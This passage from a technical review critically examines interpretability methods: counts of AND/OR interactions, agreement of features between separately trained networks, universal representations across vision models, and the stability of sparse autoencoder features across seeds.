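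Some of the difference in overlap could come from chance. Cheng and colleagues point out that ten patches form 45 sets of two and 45 sets of eight, so both orders have the same number of candidates. But chance overlap also depends on how many candidates are salient, and the networks had stronger interactions at low orders. If each network picked 20 of the 45 pairs at random, the expected IoU would be about 0.29. If each picked two of the 45 sets of eight, it would be about 0.02. Comparing the overlap at each order with its own chance level would correct for this.

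The noise test has a similar problem, since high-order interactions may be less stable partly because of how the method computes them. An interaction of order 2 combines four outputs, and one of order 6 combines 64. If noise shifts each output independently by a similar amount, the interaction's error is twice that of a single output at order 2 and eight times at order 6. In practice the shifts are partly alike and partly cancel, which makes the effect smaller. Cheng and colleagues checked that the noise is equally large relative to the pixels at every order, but that check doesn't address how the formula amplifies the noise.

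Neither test measures whether an interaction is relevant to the task, so a shortcut can pass both. For example, a watermark on all the photographs of one species could be an interaction of order 1. A combination of head and wing that identifies a species has at least order 2 and would tend to score worse.

### Effects of the mask, the patches and the fit

Masking a patch is meant to show what the network does without it, but the network also responds to the replacement. Suppose a different masking colour raises the output for the head alone from 1 to 2 in the first example. The interaction of head and wing then falls from 1.5 to 0.5, although the network and the photograph are the same. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that masking introduces bias and cite a method from their group that learns better masking values from the interactions, but their own experiments use average values for pictures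 and a standard mask token for text. Later papers from the group use learned masking values or apply the mask to features in an early layer, so their counts are hard to compare with those from 2024.

The choice of patches matters at least as much. The method needs 1,024 outputs per picture with ten patches and would need about 18 quintillion with 64, so the researchers select only a few, citing the computation required. For CIFAR-10 they drew the 12 patches at random, so they may not correspond to an eye or a wing, although the paper uses a dog's eye, nose and mouth to illustrate interactions.

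The order of an interaction also depends on how someone divides the picture into patches. If a network needs the woodpecker's whole head, the head is an interaction of order 1 when it forms one patch and of order 4 when it is split across four. The same content could then look reliable or unreliable depending on the grid.

*SPEX* (2025), which comes from outside the group, addresses the limit on the number of parts. It notes that existing methods for measuring interactions do not scale to long inputs, and uses a sparse Fourier transform to search for the important ones. It finds that a small number of interactions strongly change a language model's output. On a question-answering dataset, the interactions it found agreed with human annotations. This supports the general idea that interactions are sparse, but the method relies on sparsity and defines interactions differently, so it doesn't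 confirm the AND and OR counts. Nobody outside Zhang's group appears to have published a detailed critique of those counts.

It is unclear how much of the sparsity comes from the fitting. With ten patches, there are about 2,000 AND and OR interaction values to fit to 1,024 outputs, so many solutions are possible. The procedure picks the one with the lowest total strength, which tends to push many interactions towards zero. Cheng and colleagues also let the fit adjust each output by up to 4% of the difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked picture, to remove what they consider noise. They report that the interactions hardly change when this limit is 3% or 5%.

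Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) write in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* that the objective of the fit is designed to encourage sparsity, and that the question is whether the interactions are sparse in practice. Across image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a classifier for three-dimensional shapes, they found averages of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions per input, where each input had nine or ten parts. Model size made little difference. The 100 strongest interactions reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs almost exactly, with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match.

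The threshold is 2% of the average difference between the full and the fully masked output. The interactions of an input add up to roughly this difference, so if all were positive, at most about 50 could exceed the threshold in an average input, however many parts it had. Negative interactions raise this maximum. If positive and negative interactions cancel until only a quarter of the total strength remains, the maximum is about 200. A low count therefore mainly means that the interactions don't cancel much, and the fit minimises the total strength that determines the maximum.

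This doesn't make sparsity an artefact, because randomly assigned outputs would give strong interactions that largely cancel each other, and the 2023 proof covers AND interactions, which involve no fitting. But, as with the 2021 count of regions, the result would be more informative if compared with controls such as untrained networks or shuffled outputs.

The 2026 paper also revises the theory. It no longer rules out high-order interactions and requires only that the average output rise smoothly as more parts of the input become visible. Its upper bound on the number of salient interactions depends on how much positive and negative interactions of the same order cancel. The researchers measured this cancellation instead of deriving it, using a coefficient that is 0 when the effects of each order cancel completely and 1 when none cancel. The coefficient exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of the language-model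 inputs and 86.9% of the pictures. The bound is inversely proportional to the coefficient, so inputs with heavy cancellation could have many more salient interactions.

### Interactions that carry over to new data

The group has more recently studied which interactions generalise, meaning that they also apply to data the network has not trained on. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that the strength of generalisable interactions has a "decay-shaped" distribution, highest at order 1 and lower at higher orders, while that of non-generalisable interactions has a "spindle-shaped" one, highest at medium orders.

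Researchers followed networks through training and used the gap between training and test error to detect overfitting. Before the gap opened, the networks lost the spindle-shaped interactions that came from their random starting weights, and mostly decay-shaped ones remained. Once the networks began to overfit, the new interactions were spindle-shaped again.

Plain noise would also produce a spindle. Ten parts form ten sets of one, 252 sets of five and one set of ten, so noise spread over all the sets has its largest total in the middle. The result is therefore consistent with overfitting adding something like noise. But the shape describes a whole group of interactions, so it can't show whether a particular interaction of order 5 generalises.

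*Technical Report* (2025) tests interactions individually. Searching all the test examples for each interaction would take too long, so the method trains a second network on the test examples and checks whether the interaction also appears in that network. The report explicitly assumes that the second network captures the interactions inherent in the test data.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to VGG-16. They divided the training images of Tiny ImageNet into two halves and trained one network on each. Over 70% of the interaction strength at order 1 was generalisable, but only 32.75% at order 6. The overall share was 42.7% for positive interactions and 31.6% for negative ones, so by this test more than half of the interaction strength in the fully trained network did not generalise.

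These figures are more informative than a distribution over orders, but both halves of the data come from Tiny ImageNet, so a shortcut found throughout that dataset would count as generalisable. The second network can also overfit its own half, so an interaction may pass the test by coincidence.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether interactions recur across pictures, using 50 faces with glasses, each divided into nine parts. The 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in an average face. The figure for 100 motorbike shapes was 68.7%. Nine parts allow only about 1,000 possible interactions. The researchers also apparently compiled the list from the same examples they tested it on, so new faces would probably give a lower figure.

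In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared language models on financial texts and Wikipedia articles. They describe 50 to 150 interactions per prompt as typical. The interactions that two models shared were of lower order, and most raised the score of the predicted word. There were more unshared interactions, but these largely cancelled each other out, so Lou and colleagues regard them as noise. More advanced models shared more interactions.

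The models compared predict the same word from the same prompt, which favours agreement. The finding about cancellation still suggests that a raw count gives too much weight to interactions with little net effect. However, an unshared interaction may reflect real knowledge rather than noise, such as a rare fact that only one of the two models has learned.

### Reliable interactions in legal language models

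*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) evaluates interactions against human knowledge instead of by agreement between networks. Researchers from Zhang's group and other institutions tested four language models, two of them specialised in law, on descriptions of legal cases. Senior legal experts chose ten phrases per case, and 16 experts and volunteers marked each phrase as relevant to the verdict, irrelevant or forbidden. Forbidden phrases include those describing the actions of a different person.

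The researchers count an AND interaction as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. They divide the strength of an OR interaction equally among its phrases and count the relevant phrases' shares as reliable. They then calculate how much of the total interaction strength is reliable. They report that over half of the interactions represented unreasonable or incorrect grounds for the models' verdicts, even though the verdicts looked correct. More than 60% of the effects cancelled out.

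In one case, Andy bit Charlie and slightly injured him, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM, a legal model, correctly gave "Assault" as the verdict on Andy, but words about the killing affected the score of that verdict. "With a shovel" raised it by 0.93, and "death" lowered it by 1.04. Only 41.5% of the interaction strength was reliable, compared with 44.5% for BAI-Law, another legal model.

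Four of the ten phrases in this case were relevant, four were forbidden and two were irrelevant. If single phrases and OR interactions had random strengths, about 40% of their strength would be reliable on average, so both models did hardly better than chance on this measure. The reliable share also depends on how many relevant phrases the experts happened to select, which makes it hard to compare between cases.

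The rule for AND interactions is also strict. Any AND interaction that includes one of Bob's actions counts as unreliable, even though someone judging Andy has to read about those actions to know that Andy did not cause the death. Some of the interaction strength that the researchers classify as unreliable may therefore come from the model correctly distinguishing Andy's actions from Bob's.

These results also complicate the link between low order and reliability. "With a shovel" and "death" are interactions of order 1, the kind that did best in the tests of overlap and noise. The legal models relied mostly on low-order interactions, which the researchers interpret as guessing from local phrases without analysing the whole case. In other work, the group treats this preference as a sign of good generalisation.

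The clearest evidence of a fault comes from changing the input. In a robbery case, SaulLM gave the verdict "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a programmer. This change shows the bias without any count of interactions, although the interactions did help identify the victim's occupation as a factor to test.

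## Agreement between separately trained networks

Asking experts which phrases or image regions matter is slow, and for many classifiers nobody could list the right features in advance. Liang and colleagues instead use a second network as the standard. They train two networks for the same task and measure how much of one network's layer can be computed from a layer of the other. They call this part consistent and presume that it is reliable and that the rest is mostly unreliable knowledge or noise. Zhang's group later applied the same idea to interactions, comparing the salient ones in two networks.

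The presumption is somewhat intuitive. A feature that helps identify birds should appear in two separate training runs, while a feature that arose by chance in one run should not recur in the other.

### Rebuilding one layer from another

Two networks can hold the same content in different channels, so comparing the tenth channel of one with the tenth channel of the other would tell us little. Liang and colleagues therefore train a reconstruction network, *g*, which takes the activations *x* of a layer in one network and tries to output the activations *x*\* of a layer in the other for the same picture. With two non-linear steps, it computes

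h₂ = W₂x

h₁ = W₁[x + p₂ × ReLU(h₂ / σ₂)]

g(x) = W₀[x + p₁ × ReLU(h₁ / σ₁)]

Each W is a linear map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of each element over all pictures, puts the values on a common scale, so p₁ and p₂ roughly control how much the non-linear branches contribute.

For any one picture, each ReLU in *g* either passes its input on or blocks it. Given these states, the output of *g* is exactly a sum of components, each with an order equal to the number of ReLUs it passed through. The order 0 component, W₀x, is a purely linear translation from one network to the other. A component of order 1 or 2 is a looser match, because *g* has to predict something that the first network does not represent directly.

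Training minimises

(squared difference between g(x) and x\*) + λ × (p₁² + p₂²)

The penalty makes *g* use the linear branch wherever that is good enough. Liang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, but raised it to 8 for reconstructing AlexNet's features because they considered those features especially noisy. This difference makes it hard to compare AlexNet's split between orders with that of the other networks.

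In an invented example, networks A and B each have a layer with two independent components. In each network, one component responds to the head of a bird in a picture. The other component responds weakly along the edges of the picture in A and to the bird's torso in B.

| Component | Variance in A | Variance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 8 | 8 |
| Edge flicker | 2 | 0 |
| Torso | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 12 |
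| Share that *g* cannot rebuild from the other network | 2/10 = 0.20 | 4/12 = 0.33 |

If B stored the head in a form that needs one non-linear step to translate, the variance of 8 in A would move from order 0 to order 1, and the remainder would still be 0.20.

These are amounts of variance, not counts of units, so the 8 could come from one head detector or from ten weaker ones. Rescaling a single component also changes the shares, as it does the entropies in the count of image regions, even if the network's output stays the same. Doubling the edge flicker would quadruple its variance to 8 and raise A's remainder to 0.50. Liang and colleagues normalise the features before the reconstruction, which removes differences in overall scale, but they don't specify whether they normalise each channel separately.

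To get a count from this approach, someone would have to divide both layers into separate candidate units, such as channels or learned directions, and pair them one to one. They would also need a threshold for how well a pair must match and an estimate of how many pairs would pass it by chance.

### A weak network and a strong one

In the main experiment, the bird comparison mentioned earlier, Liang and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the weak network (57.0% accuracy), with the last 14 × 14 map of ResNet-34, the strong one (73.1%). They define AlexNet's unreliable features as the part of its layer that *g* cannot rebuild from ResNet-34's, and its blind spots as the part of ResNet-34's layer that *g* cannot rebuild from AlexNet's. In the visualisations, the unreliable features mostly looked like noise.

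Two new classifiers with the same design as AlexNet's upper layers were trained to test whether the unreliable features were harmful. The one given AlexNet's original activations reached 60.3% accuracy, and the one given only the part of those activations rebuilt from ResNet-34 reached 65.6%. Retraining the upper layers accounts for the rise from AlexNet's original 57.0% to 60.3%, so the gain from using only the rebuilt part is 5.3 percentage points.

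But *g* computes the cleaned feature entirely from ResNet-34's activations. AlexNet only provides the targets for training *g*, so a new photograph does not have to pass through AlexNet's lower layers. Suppose AlexNet's channel for red crowns misses blurred crowns, while ResNet-34 detects them. Then *g* could output a high value where AlexNet's channel was low. This would correct an error in AlexNet using information from the stronger network, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of removing noise from the benefit of adding better information.

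A more basic problem is that the test of the blind spots used ResNet-34's whole feature, which by Liang and colleagues' own definition is the sum of the blind spots and the part that *g* had rebuilt from AlexNet. They trained a classifier on this sum and report a gain of 16.1% over AlexNet's original feature. If the gain is in percentage points, the new accuracy is 57.0 + 16.1 = 73.1%, the same as ResNet-34's. The experiment therefore confirms that ResNet-34's layer supports ResNet-34's accuracy, which was already known.

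Liang and colleagues did control for another possible unfairness, which is that tuning the layers added by *g* on the labels could raise accuracy by itself. They trained *g* without labels, froze it and the layers below, and trained only the classifier on top. In later experiments, they also trained the original networks further before comparing them. Training *g* without labels and then freezing it prevents the added layers from learning from the labels, but ResNet-34's frozen features had already been learned from labels. A stricter test would find the directions in AlexNet's layer that ResNet-34 predicts badly and delete them from AlexNet's own activations, so that nothing from ResNet-34 reaches the classifier.

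### Two runs of the same design

Comparing two networks of the same design avoids the problem of one network being stronger than the other. Liang and colleagues define the instability of a layer as the variance of the remainder divided by the layer's total variance. They measured it for networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, and for networks trained on different halves of the photographs.

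| Layer | Different starting weights | Different halves of the data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv4 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 0.116 | 0.155 |
| VGG-16, conv4_3 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| VGG-16, conv5_3 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-34, last convolutional layer | 0.776 | 0.275 |

In AlexNet and VGG-16, 80% to 91% of the variance was consistent, and the later layer was always less stable than the earlier one. In the ResNet-34s that differed only in their starting weights, 78% of the variance was inconsistent. Liang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since a deep network can represent more complex patterns and needs more photographs to learn them properly.

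That explanation does not easily account for the last column. Training on half the photographs should make overfitting worse, yet the ResNet-34s trained on different halves agreed much better. The paper does not discuss this. It does not report the spread between runs, and the second value comes from a single pair of networks, so one of the two values may be a fluke. The networks were probably also much weaker than the ResNet-34 in the main experiment, since those that Liang and colleagues trained without pre-training for their next test identified only about 31% of the birds correctly.

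In that test, they took two networks of the same design, replaced a layer of the second with what *g* could rebuild from the first, and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points over the better of the two original networks. ResNet-18 gained the most (from 35.0% to 38.2%) and ResNet-50 the least (from 31.2% to 31.8%). This is better evidence for the presumption, because neither network was much stronger than the other. But the new feature draws on both training runs, and combining two networks often helps even without noise removal. The average of the two networks' predictions would have been a useful baseline.

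Gains were larger in a further set of experiments, in which the networks had learned 20 classes of everyday objects and *g* was then trained only on pictures of six kinds of animal. A classifier for these six was 8 to 16 points more accurate with the rebuilt features than with the original ones. Liang and colleagues describe this as removing features that are redundant for the new task. Training *g* on animals alone may have removed these features. Agreement between the networks is probably not the main cause, because both had also learned about buses and bottles, and their features for those could have agreed too.

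### Noise or missing knowledge

In the table of invented variances, the edge flicker and the torso each appear in one network but not the other. The method labels them according to which network is more accurate. If B is more accurate, the flicker is labeled noise in A and the torso is labeled knowledge missing from A. If A is more accurate, the labels swap, and the flicker becomes knowledge missing from B while the torso becomes noise in B. Disagreement alone therefore can't identify noise, and the measure depends on the accuracy scores it was meant to supplement.

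Other experiments by Liang and colleagues confirm that the remainder, the part of one network's features that another cannot rebuild, can be useful. They compared a VGG-16 that distinguished 320 species of birds and dogs with one that only had to tell birds from dogs. The first network could rebuild more of the second's features than the second could of the first's. Much of what the second could not rebuild was presumably knowledge about species rather than noise. They also compressed a VGG-16 by removing up to 93.3% of its weights. The features lost in compression looked trivial or noisy when visualized, but accuracy fell as more was lost.

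They also used the remainder to study distillation over several generations, in which each new network learns from the labels and from the previous network. The remainder between a generation and the newest network shrank with each generation, which they interpret as a gradual gain in knowledge. But each network partly copies its predecessor, so later generations should resemble the newest more closely even if none has learned more than the one before.

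### Features shared by many vision networks

*Convergent Learning* (2015) found that several networks reliably learn some features but not others. A larger study, *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025), compared ResNets and VGGs trained on ImageNet from different seeds. Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth, as in most of the results from Liang and colleagues.

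Kapoor and colleagues compared layers using three measures. One allows any linear map between the layers, one allows only rotations and reflections, and the strictest only pairs up channels. Rotations did nearly as well as general linear maps. Pairing channels gave lower scores, from 0.29 to 0.75 over the layers of VGG-16. Randomly rotating the channels of one network lowered the range to between 0.18 and 0.60. Individual channels thus tend to match across networks more than they would if the choice of axes were arbitrary, which supports counting channels. But many channels have no close partner, and the 2015 study concluded that networks share low-dimensional spaces without sharing the specific directions that span them.

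*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a count. The researchers showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 vision models and recorded how similar each pair of photographs was in each model's second-to-last layer. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each photograph has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and a high score means that the photograph belongs strongly to it. One dimension might group pictures of food, for example, and another red things.

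For every pair of models, an algorithm matched the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 of the other to maximize their total similarity. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for the similarity expected when the photographs are shuffled. Adding a threshold to this score would give a count of universal dimensions, but the total number of dimensions is fixed in advance because the researchers chose 50 for every model.

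The 8,100 scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed only to about 0.84, so the most widely shared dimension reached 64% of the achievable maximum. Mahner and colleagues also showed people the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. People found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques and people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out.

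These results suggest that shared features are more meaningful, at least to people. But other results from the same study suggest that the less shared features may not be just noise. The least universal dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarities as the most universal ones (the correlation between universality and contribution was 0.01). Among four models that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained only on faces had the lowest universality. It may have learned features of faces that were less useful for the other models' training.

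A model's average universality also had no relation to its accuracy on ImageNet (a correlation of −0.04 over 101 models). *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes a 2018 finding that networks which generalise better are more alike across random starting weights, while overfitted ones diverge. Both results can be true, despite seeming to conflict, because agreement may help to detect an overfitted network without being able to rank a varied collection of well-trained ones.

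In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision models at once to look for shared concepts. Its dictionary has 6,144 entries, and it must rebuild the activations of all three models from the entries active in any one of them. Over 1,000 entries were active about equally often in each model. But when an entry was active on part of a picture in one model, it was active on the same part in both others only 27% to 34% of the time, depending on the model. *SPARC* (2025), which proposes a different way to align concepts, criticises the method for this kind of inconsistency.

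The study reports that the most important concepts were also the most widely shared, with a correlation of 0.63 between how often an entry was active in all three models at once and how much it contributed to rebuilding the activations. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an entry that is active more often tends to score higher on both measures. The training also favours shared concepts, since an entry that helps rebuild the activations of three models lowers the error more than one that helps with a single model.

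Some of the entries active only in DINOv2, one of the three models, responded to lines converging towards a vanishing point, tilted views and the corners of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute these entries to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of the same picture. Liang and colleagues' rule would count such features as noise if DINOv2 were the weaker network in a comparison, although they plainly represent something in the scene.

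### Agreement by chance and agreement on errors

Some measures of agreement give high scores to unrelated layers. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examines the claim that networks become more alike as they grow more capable. It shows that, for one common family of measures, the score expected by chance grows roughly with the ratio of channels to pictures. Searching many pairs of layers for the best match raises the chance score further, so wide and deep networks look more alike than they are.

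They correct for this by shuffling the pictures in one network, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which pictures are each other's nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this, reporting that agreement extends beyond close neighbours even after correction, though it weakens under stricter measures. Liang and colleagues report no shuffled baseline for *g*, so it is unclear how much variance *g* could rebuild by chance.

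A shuffled baseline would not remove agreement that arises because both networks process the same pictures with a similar design. Kapoor and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones. By the measure that allows rotations, training raised average agreement by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half, so untrained networks already had roughly two fifths and one sixth of the final agreement, respectively. Nearly all of the rest appeared in the first pass through the training pictures, well before accuracy levelled off. They conclude that agreement comes mainly from the pictures and the design rather than from the final solution to the task. That may go too far, since one pass through ImageNet covers more than a million labelled pictures and teaches a network a good deal about the task. But the result does weaken the inference that the task needs something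 because both networks have it.

In language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612). This result may not carry over to vision, where both Kapoor and colleagues and Mahner and colleagues found the opposite. *Convergence Without Understanding* also reports that the models' representations agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, so high agreement on those problems did not indicate a correct answer.

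Shared training data can also lead two networks to agree on an error. If two bird classifiers both learn to respond to bark, that response counts as reliable even though it is a shortcut. Splitting one collection of photographs between the networks doesn't help, as with the two halves of Tiny ImageNet. A second network trained on photographs from elsewhere, with woodpeckers on metal feeders, might lack the response and so expose it. But it would probably also lack some of the first network's useful features, and someone would still have to find out which of the differences were shortcuts.

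Kapoor and colleagues tested whether networks agree on unfamiliar pictures, using 17 collections of altered or unusual images. Early layers continued to agree, but deep layers diverged more the further the pictures were from the training data. Agreement between two networks on familiar photographs is therefore a poor guide to their agreement on unfamiliar ones, particularly in the deep layers where most researchers look for concepts.

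## Features learned by sparse autoencoders

When two separately trained networks give different results, the cause may be differences between the networks themselves. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can keep one network fixed and repeat only the search for units, but the results still differ from run to run. Each unit here is a learned direction, which is a fixed mixture of a layer's channels. Researchers have tested how reliably autoencoders find these directions mainly in language models, where each activation vector belongs to a token (a word or part of a word) rather than a position in a photograph.

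### More features than channels

Fong and Vedaldi suspected that a network may need more concepts than a layer has channels. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small artificial networks can learn to represent more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. In one experiment, they trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

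Features in superposition interfere with each other. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose a layer with two channels represents red, green and blue as arrows 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 2, reading along the red arrow gives 2 and reading along each of the others gives −1, which a ReLU sets to zero. If red and green are both present at strength 2, each reads as only 1. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

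Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

### How the autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such arrows without knowing them in advance. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into one number for each entry in a dictionary. A sparsity rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. The common TopK rule keeps only the *k* largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the direction of its entry and adds up the results:

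f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimize the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between *x* and x̂, over many activation vectors. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions, and researchers usually call each entry a feature or a latent. With 16,384 entries and *k* = 64, the autoencoder describes every activation vector as a sum of 64 of these directions. An older type uses a ReLU instead of TopK and penalizes the sum of the numbers in *f*, so the number of active features can vary between inputs.

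*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the activations. If every red-crowned bird in a collection also had a barred back, one direction for both features would reconstruct the activations as well as two would, so the count could be one or two.

### The dictionary size is a choice

The researcher sets the number of entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, and never levelled off at a size that could be taken as the true number of features. The average number of features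 active on a token stayed between 35 and 44. A count of 98,304 features would therefore reflect the chosen dictionary size rather than a property of GPT-2.

The numbers of live and recurring features are more informative than the size of the dictionary. Live features are the entries that respond to at least some inputs, since training can leave others permanently inactive. Recurring features are those that closely match a feature in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. A large dictionary can have few live features, and many live features may not recur.

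### One network, several seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) counts recurring features in several language models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) counts them in 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compares three values of *k* in the small language model Pythia-70m.

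These studies compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. All of them use a threshold of 0.7, or an angle of about 45 degrees. This is stricter than it may seem, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles.

| Study | Language model | Dictionary size | What counts as a match | Features that recur |
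|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | The same partner by encoder and by decoder direction, with both cosines at least 0.7 | 42%, in one other run |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | As above | 30%, in one other run |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 768 to 98,304 | Decoder cosine above 0.7 with any entry of a dictionary of the same size | 94%, in one other run |
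| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with any entry | 52%, in at least 95% of 95 other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 64 | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | As above | 64%, in both of two other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 128 | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | As above | 56%, in both of two other runs |
| Lim and colleagues, *k* = 256 | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | As above | 3.4%, in both of two other runs |

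Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They report that using each entry's nearest neighbour instead would hardly change the result, so the pairing method probably doesn't explain why their 42% is so far below the 94% from Leask and colleagues. The type of autoencoder is a likelier cause, because Leask and colleagues used the older ReLU type for GPT-2, and Paulo and Belrose found that this type agrees more across seeds than TopK, even at equal sparsity. They also found that overlap fell with larger dictionaries and higher *k*, and rose with longer training.

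For each feature, Gerasimov and colleagues estimated a reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match. They called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. Of the features, 52% were stable, about 10% were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between. The average rate was about 75%, so two runs chosen at random would share roughly three quarters of their features. A researcher could report that 52% or 75% of the features in the same dictionaries recur, depending on how many runs have to agree.

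A high share of stable features can also come from a worse description of the layer. With about 62 active features per token, the ReLU type had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reproduced only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK with *k* = 64. For TopK, raising *k* from 32 to 80 improved the reconstruction from 86% to 90% but lowered the stable share from 62% to 50%. Longer training reduced the unstable share in the main setting, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

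Lim and colleagues found large differences between the total, live and stable counts. At *k* = 64, about 7,970 of the 8,192 entries were live, meaning active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, and about 5,260 were stable. At *k* = 256, only about 1,750 were live and 280 stable. Dead entries explain part of this drop, but the share of live features that were stable also fell, to about 16%. Setting a separate threshold for each *k*, based on the similarity of random features, raised the share of matches at *k* = 256 to no more than 15%.

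They don't settle on a cause, but the feature activations at *k* = 256 were hardly sparse. If 256 of the 1,750 live features are active on every token, each feature is active on average on about one token in seven, compared with one in 125 at *k* = 64. The layer has only 512 dimensions, so the autoencoder could use half that many directions for each token. With that much freedom, many different dictionaries can probably reconstruct the layer's activations about equally well.

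In all three TopK studies, the runs also used the same text in the same order, and their seeds changed only the starting weights. Agreement could be lower if the order of the text also differed between runs. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Missing features or a redivided space

An unstable feature may stand for something that other runs failed to find. It may also lie in a space that all the runs found but divided into different directions. Suppose one autoencoder learns three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

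(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

Another learns these three:

(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The features in the second set are also at right angles to each other and span the same space as the first set. But the highest cosine between a feature from one set and a feature from the other is 2/3, or about 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7. A count of recurring features would be zero, even though the features from both runs cover the same part of the layer's space.

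If unstable features are missing from other runs, the count from any single run is too low, and one would have to combine runs to approach the full number. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M and found that about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the others. In total, roughly 103,000 features appeared in only one run, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. But if the runs divide the same space differently, many of these features are the same content counted again. One could instead report the number of dimensions of the shared space (three in the example), but that would not be a count of concepts.

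Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence for redivision. They generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Redivision can therefore make features unstable even when all the runs contain the same underlying structure.

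In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupied a smaller space than the stable ones. Their effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions a set of directions fills) was about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for the stable features. The main directions of this space in one run also described the unstable features of other runs well. However, the layer has 768 dimensions, so the shared space covers about 60% of them, a far larger share than a plane covers in 32 dimensions. There were also about five times as many stable features as unstable ones, and a larger set of directions tends to fill more dimensions anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that redivision causes every unstable feature.

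Each unstable feature contributed little. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still degraded the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable features did. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

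Paulo and Belrose found many features without a match that were easy to interpret, so a feature can be unstable without being noise. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to something unrelated. The other run may have missed the feature, or it may represent the same names with a mixture of several features. Comparing features one pair at a time can't distinguish between these cases.

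### Predicting stability from one run

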